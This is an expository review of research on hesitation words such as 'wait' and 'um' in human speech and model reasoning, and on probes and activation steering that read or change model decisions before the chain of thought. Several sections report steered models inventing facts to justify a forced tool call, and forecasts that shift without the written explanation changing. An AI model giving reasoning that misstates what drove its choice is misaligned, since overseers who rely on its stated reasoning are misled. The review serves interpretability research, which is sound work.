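People tend to hesitate before words that are hard to predict. In *Word Predictability After Hesitations*, Shriberg and Stolcke (1996) studied recordings of people planning air travel with a computer and of people talking on the telephone. They estimated the probability of each word from the one or two words before it. Words after "uh", "um" or a repetition such as "on the on the" were less probable than words in fluent speech.

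Speakers might hesitate because many words could come next, or because the word they are about to say is unusual. To separate these explanations, Shriberg and Stolcke compared words that followed the same preceding word, so that the entropy of the next word was the same with and without a hesitation. The words after hesitations were still less probable. Entropy also mattered, but its rank correlation with the chance of a hesitation was only .13 to .22. Whether a speaker says "um" therefore depends partly on the word they are about to say, whereas token entropy reflects only the range of words that could come next.

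Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, repeated the comparison with 1,469 video conversations and a language model that could use more than half a minute of earlier speech. The surprise of each word, which is −log₂ of its probability, averaged about 4 bits. A word just after "um", "uh" or "like" had 1.71 bits more, which makes it about 3.3 times less probable. But fillers, pauses and drawn-out words together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in surprise, so a single "um" reveals little about the next word.

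To test whether the fillers had confused the language model, Bergey and DeDeo deleted them from 558 examples and measured the next word's surprisal again. It rose by 1.7 bits on average, so the model had apparently been using the filler as a sign that a less predictable word was coming. Learning to predict text is evidently enough to learn what tends to follow a hesitation, and it may also be enough to learn where to write one.

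None of this shows that the speakers were deliberating. Finding an uncommon word can take time even when a speaker has no doubt about what to say. *Lexical influences on disfluency production* describes experiments that made pictures harder to name, sometimes by blurring them, which reliably led to more disfluency. A person who says "um" at a blurred picture may only be having trouble seeing it. People can also deliberate before a predictable word. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher who may pause to make sure before telling a student that their grade is an F, because a mistake would be serious.

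Speakers may also use fillers deliberately. *Semantic interference affects speech production by increasing disfluencies, not errors* notes that some disfluencies may be intentional signals of a delay, which a speaker might use to avoid being interrupted.

"Maybe" and "perhaps" are even less direct evidence of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences, and that hedging can protect them from blame if they are wrong. The words are also imprecise. In studies the paper reviews, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. When Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial language models, expressions of confidence and doubt ranged from perfectly matching whether the answers were correct to indicating the opposite.

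### Where models get "wait"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a model that has only learned to predict text. During this training, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent. Some reports described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its own work.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces the word "wait". They collected 120 versions of models from different stages of training, gave them competition mathematics problems, and counted how often each wrote the word. The table shows some of the results.

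| Model | Training step | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning, base without "wait" | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning, base almost without "wait" | 71.2%, 79.0% | Below 0.01, 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating written chains of thought | 35.8%, 89.5% | Below 0.01, 3.25 |
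| OLMo-3 7B | Further text prediction on selected data | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning, base with "wait" | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |

Reinforcement learning almost never introduced the word "wait". In 18 runs that started from base models that didn't use it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only General-Reasoner began to write it at a noticeable rate. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though its improvement in accuracy looks larger than it was because the base model did badly with the prompt format. Other phrases, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

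Training data introduced the word "wait". Fourteen models whose base models did not use it were trained on written chains of thought, and 13 of them began using it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the word appeared when they added reasoning text to the data. This evidence identifies the stage of training that introduced the word, but not the particular documents. It comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters solving problems in English.

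Once a model uses the word "wait", reinforcement learning can make it more common or eliminate it. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate in OLMo-3, but a different version of the method did not increase it in the same base model. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in about three million tokens, while the model's accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. The frequency of "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

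A model's "wait" may still be a response to something. People also learn the word from others, and they use it when they notice a mistake. To test whether a model does the same, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1 per cent of the openings with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent.

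Two quantities from signal detection theory summarise this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the rate of "wait" after errors, and F is the rate after correct steps. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A larger d′ means that the word distinguishes errors from correct steps better, and a smaller c means that the model writes it more readily. Before reinforcement learning, d′ was .77 and c was .46. Afterwards, z(H) is .63 and z(F) is −.66, so d′ is 1.29 and c is about .01. The word now distinguishes errors better, but the model also writes it more often after correct steps.

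This is good evidence for the sensitivity test, because the experimenters changed only whether the solution contained an error. But it doesn't show that a typical "wait" marks a mistake. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error. At the later rates, "wait" would follow about 37 of those 50 steps and 241 of the 950 correct ones, so only 13 per cent of the uses of "wait" would follow an error.

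### Hesitation before and after the answer settles

If hesitation words reflect uncertainty about the answer, they should be rarer when the model already has one. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU questions by having a second language model label the paragraphs of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in which R1 reconsidered something, had a sudden realisation or backtracked. In 215 of 522 responses, their probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout. The table compares these responses with the other 307.

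| Per 100 paragraphs | Probe confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty. The difference is some evidence for this, but responses in which the probe was confident throughout still had such moments at 44 per cent of the usual rate. The paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which is too strong. The confident responses would account for about a quarter of all these moments if they were as long on average as the others, and about 13 per cent if they were half as long.

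The labels may also contain errors. Kou and colleagues had two language models and a panel of people judge which of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 revised an earlier step. In the people's labels, the weighted share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent with reinforcement learning, but in one model's labels for the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent. Boppana and colleagues used a different judge on a different task, so their counts aren't necessarily wrong, but this disagreement is a reason to check them against human labels.

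Scalena and colleagues instead calculated, for each of three models, how many sentences had a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words, before and after the sentence at which the forced answer settled. The rates were similar on both sides. For example, about 12 per cent of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but", whether or not the answer had settled. "Let's" was slightly more common beforehand in two of the models, but no word's rate changed in the same direction in all three. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wait" whether the answer has settled.

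These results are compatible because Boppana and colleagues compare different responses, while Scalena and colleagues compare positions within a response. Suppose a model begins 4 per cent of its sentences with "wait" on hard questions and 2 per cent on easy ones, and that the rate stays constant throughout each response. Hesitations would then be twice as common in responses to hard questions, even though the rate did not fall when the answer settled.

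Question difficulty could explain the difference that Boppana and colleagues found, since harder questions may both lower the probe's confidence and give a model more steps to check. The hesitation words would then indicate that a question is hard without tracking the model's progress towards an answer.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether hesitations appeared near shifts in the probe's predictions. They counted a shift when the leading answer's probability changed by at least 20 percentage points from one paragraph to the next, and looked for hesitations within ten paragraphs of it. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times, which would fit a model that hesitates in writing after its answer has already changed. On the harder GPQA questions, this pattern disappeared. In gpt-oss-120b, hesitations tended to come before shifts, which would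 fit a model that changes its answer because of what it has just written. The results also varied substantially with the window size and the shift threshold. So we can't assume that the Python question, on which the text and the probe changed together, is typical.

Hesitation may still be useful after an answer has settled, because later reasoning can protect the answer from a mistake. A model that writes "wait" as a routine prompt to check its work could use the word equally often before and after the answer settles, and the word could still matter when there is an error to find. Scalena and colleagues caution that later text may have uses that forced answers don't reveal.

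### Cutting the text and removing the words

Hesitation words also appear where token entropy is high. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues examined a 7B model trained on R1's output as it solved mathematics problems in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026). They selected the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each response, then kept only places where most tokens in a window of five were in that group. "Maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait" and "check" were among the most frequent words there. Jiang and colleagues suggest the model is deliberating between several paths at these points.

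The counts alone can't show this, because a word that is common everywhere will also be common at uncertain places. They need to be compared with the word's frequency in the rest of the text. The windows also make it hard to tell which token is uncertain. A model could give "maybe" a high probability but spread its probability across many suggestions that might follow, much as "um" in speech tends to come before a less predictable word.

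Jiang and colleagues then cut each chain of thought at one of these uncertain points and made the model answer. Cutting at the last uncertain point removed 26.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Cutting at the fourth from last removed 67.4 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The last part of the reasoning was therefore mostly unnecessary on these problems. But cutting at an ordinary token equally late in the text might have had just as little effect on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that hesitation in particular was useless.

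They also trained models to avoid late uncertainty. For each problem, they sampled several responses and took the shortest correct one as a reference. In longer correct responses, they reduced the reward for high-entropy tokens beyond that length. Across four sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5B model's responses shrank from 6,467 to 3,048 tokens on average, while accuracy rose from 64.9 to 68.7 per cent. The training also rewarded correct answers, which may account for the higher accuracy. Still, much of the model's late, uncertain text was unnecessary.

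To find out what a hesitation word does, an experimenter has to change only that word. Speech researchers have the same problem. *What makes a good pause?* (2023) inserts and removes fillers because places with and without them may differ in other ways. For language models, Kou and colleagues cite an experiment by Chenlong Wang and colleagues (2025) in which suppressing words such as "wait" did little harm to models trained with reinforcement learning.

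In their own experiment with the 512 solutions, the model reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning when the sentences in the training examples opened with "Next" instead of "Wait". Both results suggest that models can solve mathematics problems without "wait", as Open-Reasoner-Zero does.

A model can reconsider a step without writing "wait". OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B learned from R1's chains of thought but rarely writes "wait", and opens many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. If a model keeps its accuracy when an experimenter blocks "wait", the word may have had no effect, or the model may have reconsidered the same step after writing "but".

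## Rhymes and tool calls chosen before the text shows them

If a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait", it may also make a choice before that choice shows in its text. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

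### Two rhymes at the line break

To see how Claude arrived at the rhyme, the researchers built a more readable approximation of its computations from features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". They traced which features contributed to each word of the line. At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

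The researchers tested this on Claude itself by suppressing some features and activating others. When they suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, the second line had ended in "peaceful night" but became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention affected the rhyme only when the researchers made it at the line break.

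This is unusually direct evidence for the alternatives test, because features for two candidate words were active at once and changing those features changed the line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan.

An early choice can be undetectable from the entropy of the word that expresses it, as with the verdicts in Xu's experiment. Suppose that after "His hunger was", the model gives "like" a probability of .8 and "a" a probability of .2, and that "like" always leads to "rabbit" and "a" always leads to "habit". The token entropy is then .72 bits, all of it information about the rhyme. If the model picks "like", "rabbit" is certain three words later, so the entropy there is zero.

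### A rhyme that is readable but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for similar planning in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest models, these probes did much better than probes that used activations from the words just after the break. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequency, so the models seem to carry information about later words only when the task calls for it.

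Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the lines switched to the other rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of couplets and has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line, so the probes had found information that the models did not use.

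In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered rhymes and answers in advance in many models. According to Ma and Rui, however, most open models with up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line. Steering at that word may change what the second line has to rhyme with, rather than a rhyme the model has already chosen. There is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B choose a rhyme at the line break, but not that language models in general do.

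### Tool calls before the first word of reasoning

A model that can use external tools, such as a weather service, must either call one or respond without it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied this choice in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. When2Call includes requests for which the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or explain that its tools can't help. The other, based on BFCL, mixes requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can.

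The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first token of reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool with an AUROC above .90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above .95 in three of the four cases. Performance was lower at a point about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, but was close to perfect again by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

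The early probes may not have detected a decision, because the prompt lists the available tools. If someone asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, the model's activations may represent the mismatch. A probe could then predict that the model won't call the tool, even if the model hasn't yet settled what to do. Testing the probes only on requests where the model made the wrong choice would help to show whether they detect the model's decision or the tools' suitability, because in those cases the model either calls an unsuitable tool or fails to call a suitable one.

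To steer the model, the researchers used a difference between average activations, as Zur and colleagues did for the book problem. They subtracted the average before "no call" responses from the average before "call" responses. Adding a multiple of this difference pushes the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting one pushes it away. The table gives the flip rates at the greatest strength with reasoning switched on, each based on 100 requests.

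| Model and benchmark | Calls that steering prevented | Calls that steering added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, where activations were of similar size, and it flipped no choices. The effect therefore depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. This differs from the even-or-odd task, where steering changed no verdicts.

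### What a flip rate of 11 or 79 per cent means

A flip rate depends on how strongly the model favoured its original choice, as well as on whether the steering direction affects that choice. Suppose the margins against calling a tool in four cases are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and steering adds 3 in favour of calling. The first two choices flip and the others don't, so the flip rate is 50 per cent, even though steering shifted all four margins by the same amount. Adding 5 instead would flip three of the four choices.

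Two examples in the paper fit this pattern. In the one that flipped, the probe had given a tool call a probability of .16 (log-odds of −1.7). In the one that did not, the probability was 7.5 in a billion (log-odds of −18.7). But the researchers selected these examples as illustrations, and another choice flipped even though the probe had given it a probability above 99.9 per cent.

A low rate therefore doesn't show that the early state is irrelevant, and a high rate may only show that the steering was strong. Whether the rate rises with steering strength is more informative. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, steering prevented 10, 26 and then 49 per cent of calls as the strength tripled. For GLM-Z1-9B on the same benchmark, the figures stayed at 10, 9 and 11 per cent, so most of its calls must have depended on something other than this direction.

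The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses to which steering added a call fell from 62 to 29 per cent on When2Call and from 53 to 27 per cent on BFCL, so much of the effect may have built up during the reasoning. The experiment shows that this direction influences the choice, but not that its value before the reasoning determines the outcome.

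### Reasons for a choice the model was pushed into

When steering flipped a choice, the reasoning that followed often justified the new one. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but concluded that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

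Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare each steered response with the original. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed about 58 responses in which steering had added a call. In 53 of these, they found that the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user intentions that supported the call. In 18 of 27 responses where steering prevented a call, the main change was that the model hedged more or kept re-evaluating the same points. One model that had been ready to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton instead expressed doubt about whether it also needed the state, wrote almost three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

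These examples show that reasoning can support a choice it did not produce, and that steering can create what looks like hesitation. They don't show that models usually reason this way. If no tool fits a request, the model can't argue for calling one without inventing or ignoring something, so steering it toward a call almost guarantees bad arguments. Without steering, the same early preference for a tool call might have come from a good reason that the text then stated correctly.

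### Answers and forecasts before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes similar experiments on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models not trained as reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether a statement about sports was plausible. Probes predicted the answers from activations just before the chain of thought. Their AUROC was at least .98 for anachronisms and social norms, but only .69 to .88 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

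Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction and, for comparison, along random perpendicular directions of the same length. The probe's direction always flipped more answers, but the random directions still flipped up to about half, as would happen if steering damaged a model and it began to guess. The researchers considered two ways steering might change an answer without acting on an early decision.

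Steering might simply damage the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that the reasoning often remained coherent and contained a falsehood chosen to fit the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Their own classification weakens this reply. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a judge model put 47 in this category and classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks more like damage.

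Alternatively, steering might change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. As evidence against this, Cox and colleagues cite 40 of the 200 responses, in which the reasoning was correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. But steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it could have made "no" more likely directly at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

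They also tested one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. A probe predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above .9, but steering changed barely more answers than a random push did. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text they have already written. The tool-call results show that some reasoning models respond to steering, so its effect may depend on the model, the task or the direction used.

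Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that a model trained to forecast news events could often give its final answer before reasoning. They compared its usual forecasts with answers it was forced to give before any reasoning. The two matched on 67 per cent of questions, and the model's stated confidence was almost the same in both (a rank correlation of .90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 per cent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time.

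Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. A smaller version of the forecaster, when allowed to reason, gave its most common answer in only 30 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the temperature. Forecasts may also be an especially favourable case, because the prompt usually contains the relevant news articles and further reasoning can't supply missing evidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured entropy over the complete answers the model might give before reasoning. Accuracy after reasoning was 56 per cent for the third of questions with the lowest entropy, 39 per cent for the middle third and 13 per cent for the highest. They used a classifier based on this entropy to choose when the model should answer at once, which saved 30 to 47 per cent of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Entropy was useful here because it covered competing answers instead of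 the next word. But the correct answer appeared in the prompt for only 5 per cent of the questions with the highest entropy, compared with 16 per cent at low entropy, so high entropy may reflect missing information more than closely matched reasons for different answers.

The forecasts also provide some evidence for the sensitivity test. When the researchers removed one news article from the smaller model's prompt, the stated probability moved by more than .05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Random variation may explain some of these shifts, since each probability was an average of only three responses. But a probe on the activations correctly predicted the direction of the shift in 79 per cent of the 107, so the article probably affected the forecast without affecting the explanation.

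### Pushing a model where it would not go

Steering can produce activations that never occur when the model runs normally, and the model's response to them may reveal little about its usual behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions do this. They cite Anthropic's study as an example of work that multiplies features by up to 15 times. They also showed, in small artificial networks, that an unnatural activation can trigger a normally inactive pathway and still produce exactly the output the experimenter predicted. The experiment would then appear to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

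Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural activations are not always harmful, because the unusual part may not affect later layers. The controls in the tool-call and yes-or-no experiments make general disruption a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out a hidden pathway that only the chosen direction triggers. This is less of a concern for the Gemma-3-27B result because Ma and Rui copied whole activations from another real couplet, although these may still not have fitted the rest of the poem.

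*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested whether the size of the disturbance could explain its steering results by comparing the shift caused by steering with the natural variation in activations. Interventions at two neighbouring tokens moved the activations about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved path that natural examples follow, instead of in a straight line that may leave that path.

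### An early lean that reasoning can overturn

Even if steering acts on a state that the model normally uses, that state may be only a bias. In the drift diffusion model, such a bias is a starting point x closer to one boundary. With drift v and boundaries at 0 and a, the total finishes at the upper boundary with probability

P = (1 − exp(−2vx)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

Suppose that a is 2, the upper boundary means "yes" and the total starts at 1.6. With almost no evidence either way, the answer is "yes" 80 per cent of the time. This falls to 44 per cent with a drift of 1 towards "no", and to 20 per cent with a drift of 2. A probe that read the starting point would predict most answers when the evidence was weak, and steering that moved the starting point would change some of them. Both results would seem to show an early decision, even though later evidence could still change the answer.

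Giving a model reasons against its answer can help separate a bias from a settled choice. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task, and either replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis or edited it to imply the wrong answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed without reasoning | Answer changed after misleading reasoning |
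|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | .99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | .99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | .81–.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | .69–.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Probes could predict the answers about anachronisms almost perfectly before the reasoning, but misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later reasons can defeat them. The answers about social norms were just as predictable but much harder to overturn, so high probe accuracy doesn't show how firmly a model holds an answer. If a model gives the same answer without reasoning, that doesn't show it had the answer beforehand either, because it might work the answer out when it has to reply.

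*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a possible case of Qwen3-8B leaning towards one answer and then giving the other. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, though the car has to be there to be washed. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the model's answer just before it made its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking, but also for 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17 per cent of the time.

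Jo suggests that walking was the default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrode it. This is plausible, since nine of the ten recommendations to drive came with reasoning switched on. But if the reasoning had already changed the answer, the oracle should have detected "drive" by then. It may have been detecting a tendency toward the wrong answer, or it may have been unreliable. Even when the activations included the recommendation to walk, it identified the answer in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked an open question, and in 11 when Jo named both options.

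Han and colleagues raised the problem that a probe may detect only the next word. This is unlikely when the probe predicts an answer hundreds of tokens away. But the answer is not always present in advance. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4 per cent of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step of reasoning.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a similar result for a choice of action. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak or stay silent at different points in a group conversation. Its choice became readable during its reasoning, whereas the choice of a version trained to decide without reasoning was readable by the end of the prompt. The original model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it did not reason first, compared with 23.2 per cent if it did.

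## Probes that read the next word rather than the decision

Suppose a model is working out which of five suspects committed a crime. It writes "It can't have been Anna", and later "so it must have been Ben". Both times, the activations at "been" must contain whatever the model needs to produce the name that follows. A probe for the culprit could therefore succeed just before "Ben" by detecting the next word, whether or not the model had decided anything.

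Such a probe could make a decision seem to develop gradually. If Ben's name accounts for 30 per cent of the names in the first half of the text and 80 per cent in the second, a probe that only detects the next name will become more accurate in the same proportions.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why activations contain information about more than the next word. Training directly rewards activations that help predict the next token. It also rewards information that the model will use later, when it processes other tokens. And because the same weights process every token, a feature that is useful in one place can also appear in another where it does nothing. Either of the last two effects could produce an early trace of the final answer, but training most directly rewards information about the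 next word.

### Two probes at the same token

Han and colleagues tested for this problem on the synthetic puzzles where Qwen3.5-4B's answer was unreadable halfway through the reasoning. Each puzzle introduces every candidate once and in the same role, so no surface clue reveals the answer. In responses that ended correctly, they found the first wrong candidate the model named, as long as it had not already named the right one. At the token just before that name, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. The next candidate and the final answer always differ at these positions, so detecting the next word helps only the first probe.

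Across 353 responses, the next-mention probe had an accuracy of .966, where chance was .234. The final-answer probe had an accuracy of .221, where chance was .186. The chance levels differ because the next mention is always a wrong candidate. With five candidates, guessing finds the final answer 1/5 of the time, but a probe that had merely learned to exclude the right answer would find the next mention 1/4 of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

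gap = (A_M − c_M) − (A_F − c_F)

A is a probe's accuracy and c is its chance level, for the next mention M and the final answer F. The figures above give

(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) = .732 − .035 = .697

The paper reports .696, a difference that rounding can explain.

The next mention was also much easier to read than the final answer at layer 20 of 32, with an accuracy of .906 compared with .212, so the gap wasn't limited to the last layer, which has to prepare the next token. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, .393 four tokens before, and .857 one token before. It fell to .389 two tokens after.

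The probe might have missed the answer because it was too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added a representation of the correct candidate to the activations at full strength, a tenth and about a thirtieth, and retrained the final-answer probe each time. Its accuracy was .975, .317 and .249. Even the lowest of these was higher than its accuracy on the unmodified activations (.221). The probe can therefore detect answers planted this way, but the model may represent its own answer in a very different form.

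The results also don't show that the answer was absent. An excess of .035 over chance is too small to interpret with 353 responses. In a larger set of 883, which included places where the model had already named the answer, the final-answer probe reached .232 against a chance level of .187, a difference that is unlikely to be luck.

### A setting where the final answer won

Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, using rules they had fixed before collecting the data. With thinking enabled, the model wrote a chain of thought before answering each MMLU multiple-choice question. The researchers tested attention probes at every token in the reasoning where an option letter appeared within the next 64 tokens and the first such letter differed from the final answer. For this model, the baseline in the table is the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter.

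| Model and task | Next mention, above baseline | Final answer, above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | .732 | .035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic puzzles | .623 | .048 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | .494 | −.007 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, layer 22 | .230 | .628 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, layer 31 | .173 | .576 |

A probe could read Qwen3-8B's final answer even before the model had mentioned any option, scoring .402 above the baseline. Repeating the last letter mentioned would have gained only .175. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe named the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent, so it was evidently reading the answer the model would give rather than the correct one.

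The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. A rule that guessed one letter per question, chosen with perfect hindsight, would always get the final answer right but would get the next mention right only 57.7 per cent of the time.

It isn't clear what reversed the result, since the model, the task, the probe and the positions tested all changed at once. The reversal may not require a different model. When Qwen3.5-4B answered MMLU questions under the new procedure, its final answer was also the easier one to read, by .356 at layer 19. But Han and colleagues ran that analysis only after a check on the probes' training had failed, and they treat it as exploratory.

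The type of probe could explain the reversal. Activations just before a name may mostly encode that name, while information about the final answer is at other tokens, which only an attention probe can read. This would explain why attention probes did much better than single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1. Han and colleagues also tried attention probes on the puzzles, but most of the next-mention probes failed to learn. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved on their training data. A probe's failure to learn is not evidence about what the activations contain, so the comparison remains unfinished.

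### Readable information and used information

Researchers debated what a successful probe shows well before reasoning models existed. One worry was that the probe itself had learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

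A probe with a hidden layer identified real parts of speech 97.3 per cent of the time and the random labels 92.8 per cent. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about ELMo. Memorisation was also a risk in the puzzle experiments. Han and colleagues trained larger probes on activations from before the reasoning, and their accuracy reached .959 on the training puzzles but never exceeded .193 on new ones.

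Testing the probe with random labels would not expose the next-word problem, though. That test catches memorisation, and a probe that detects the next word is picking up information that really is in the activations. The mistake is treating the next word as the model's decision.

A model also might not use the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from one such model's activations 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations that the models started with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem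 to training the probe separately from the model, which means researchers can't tell from the probe's accuracy what the model does with the information.

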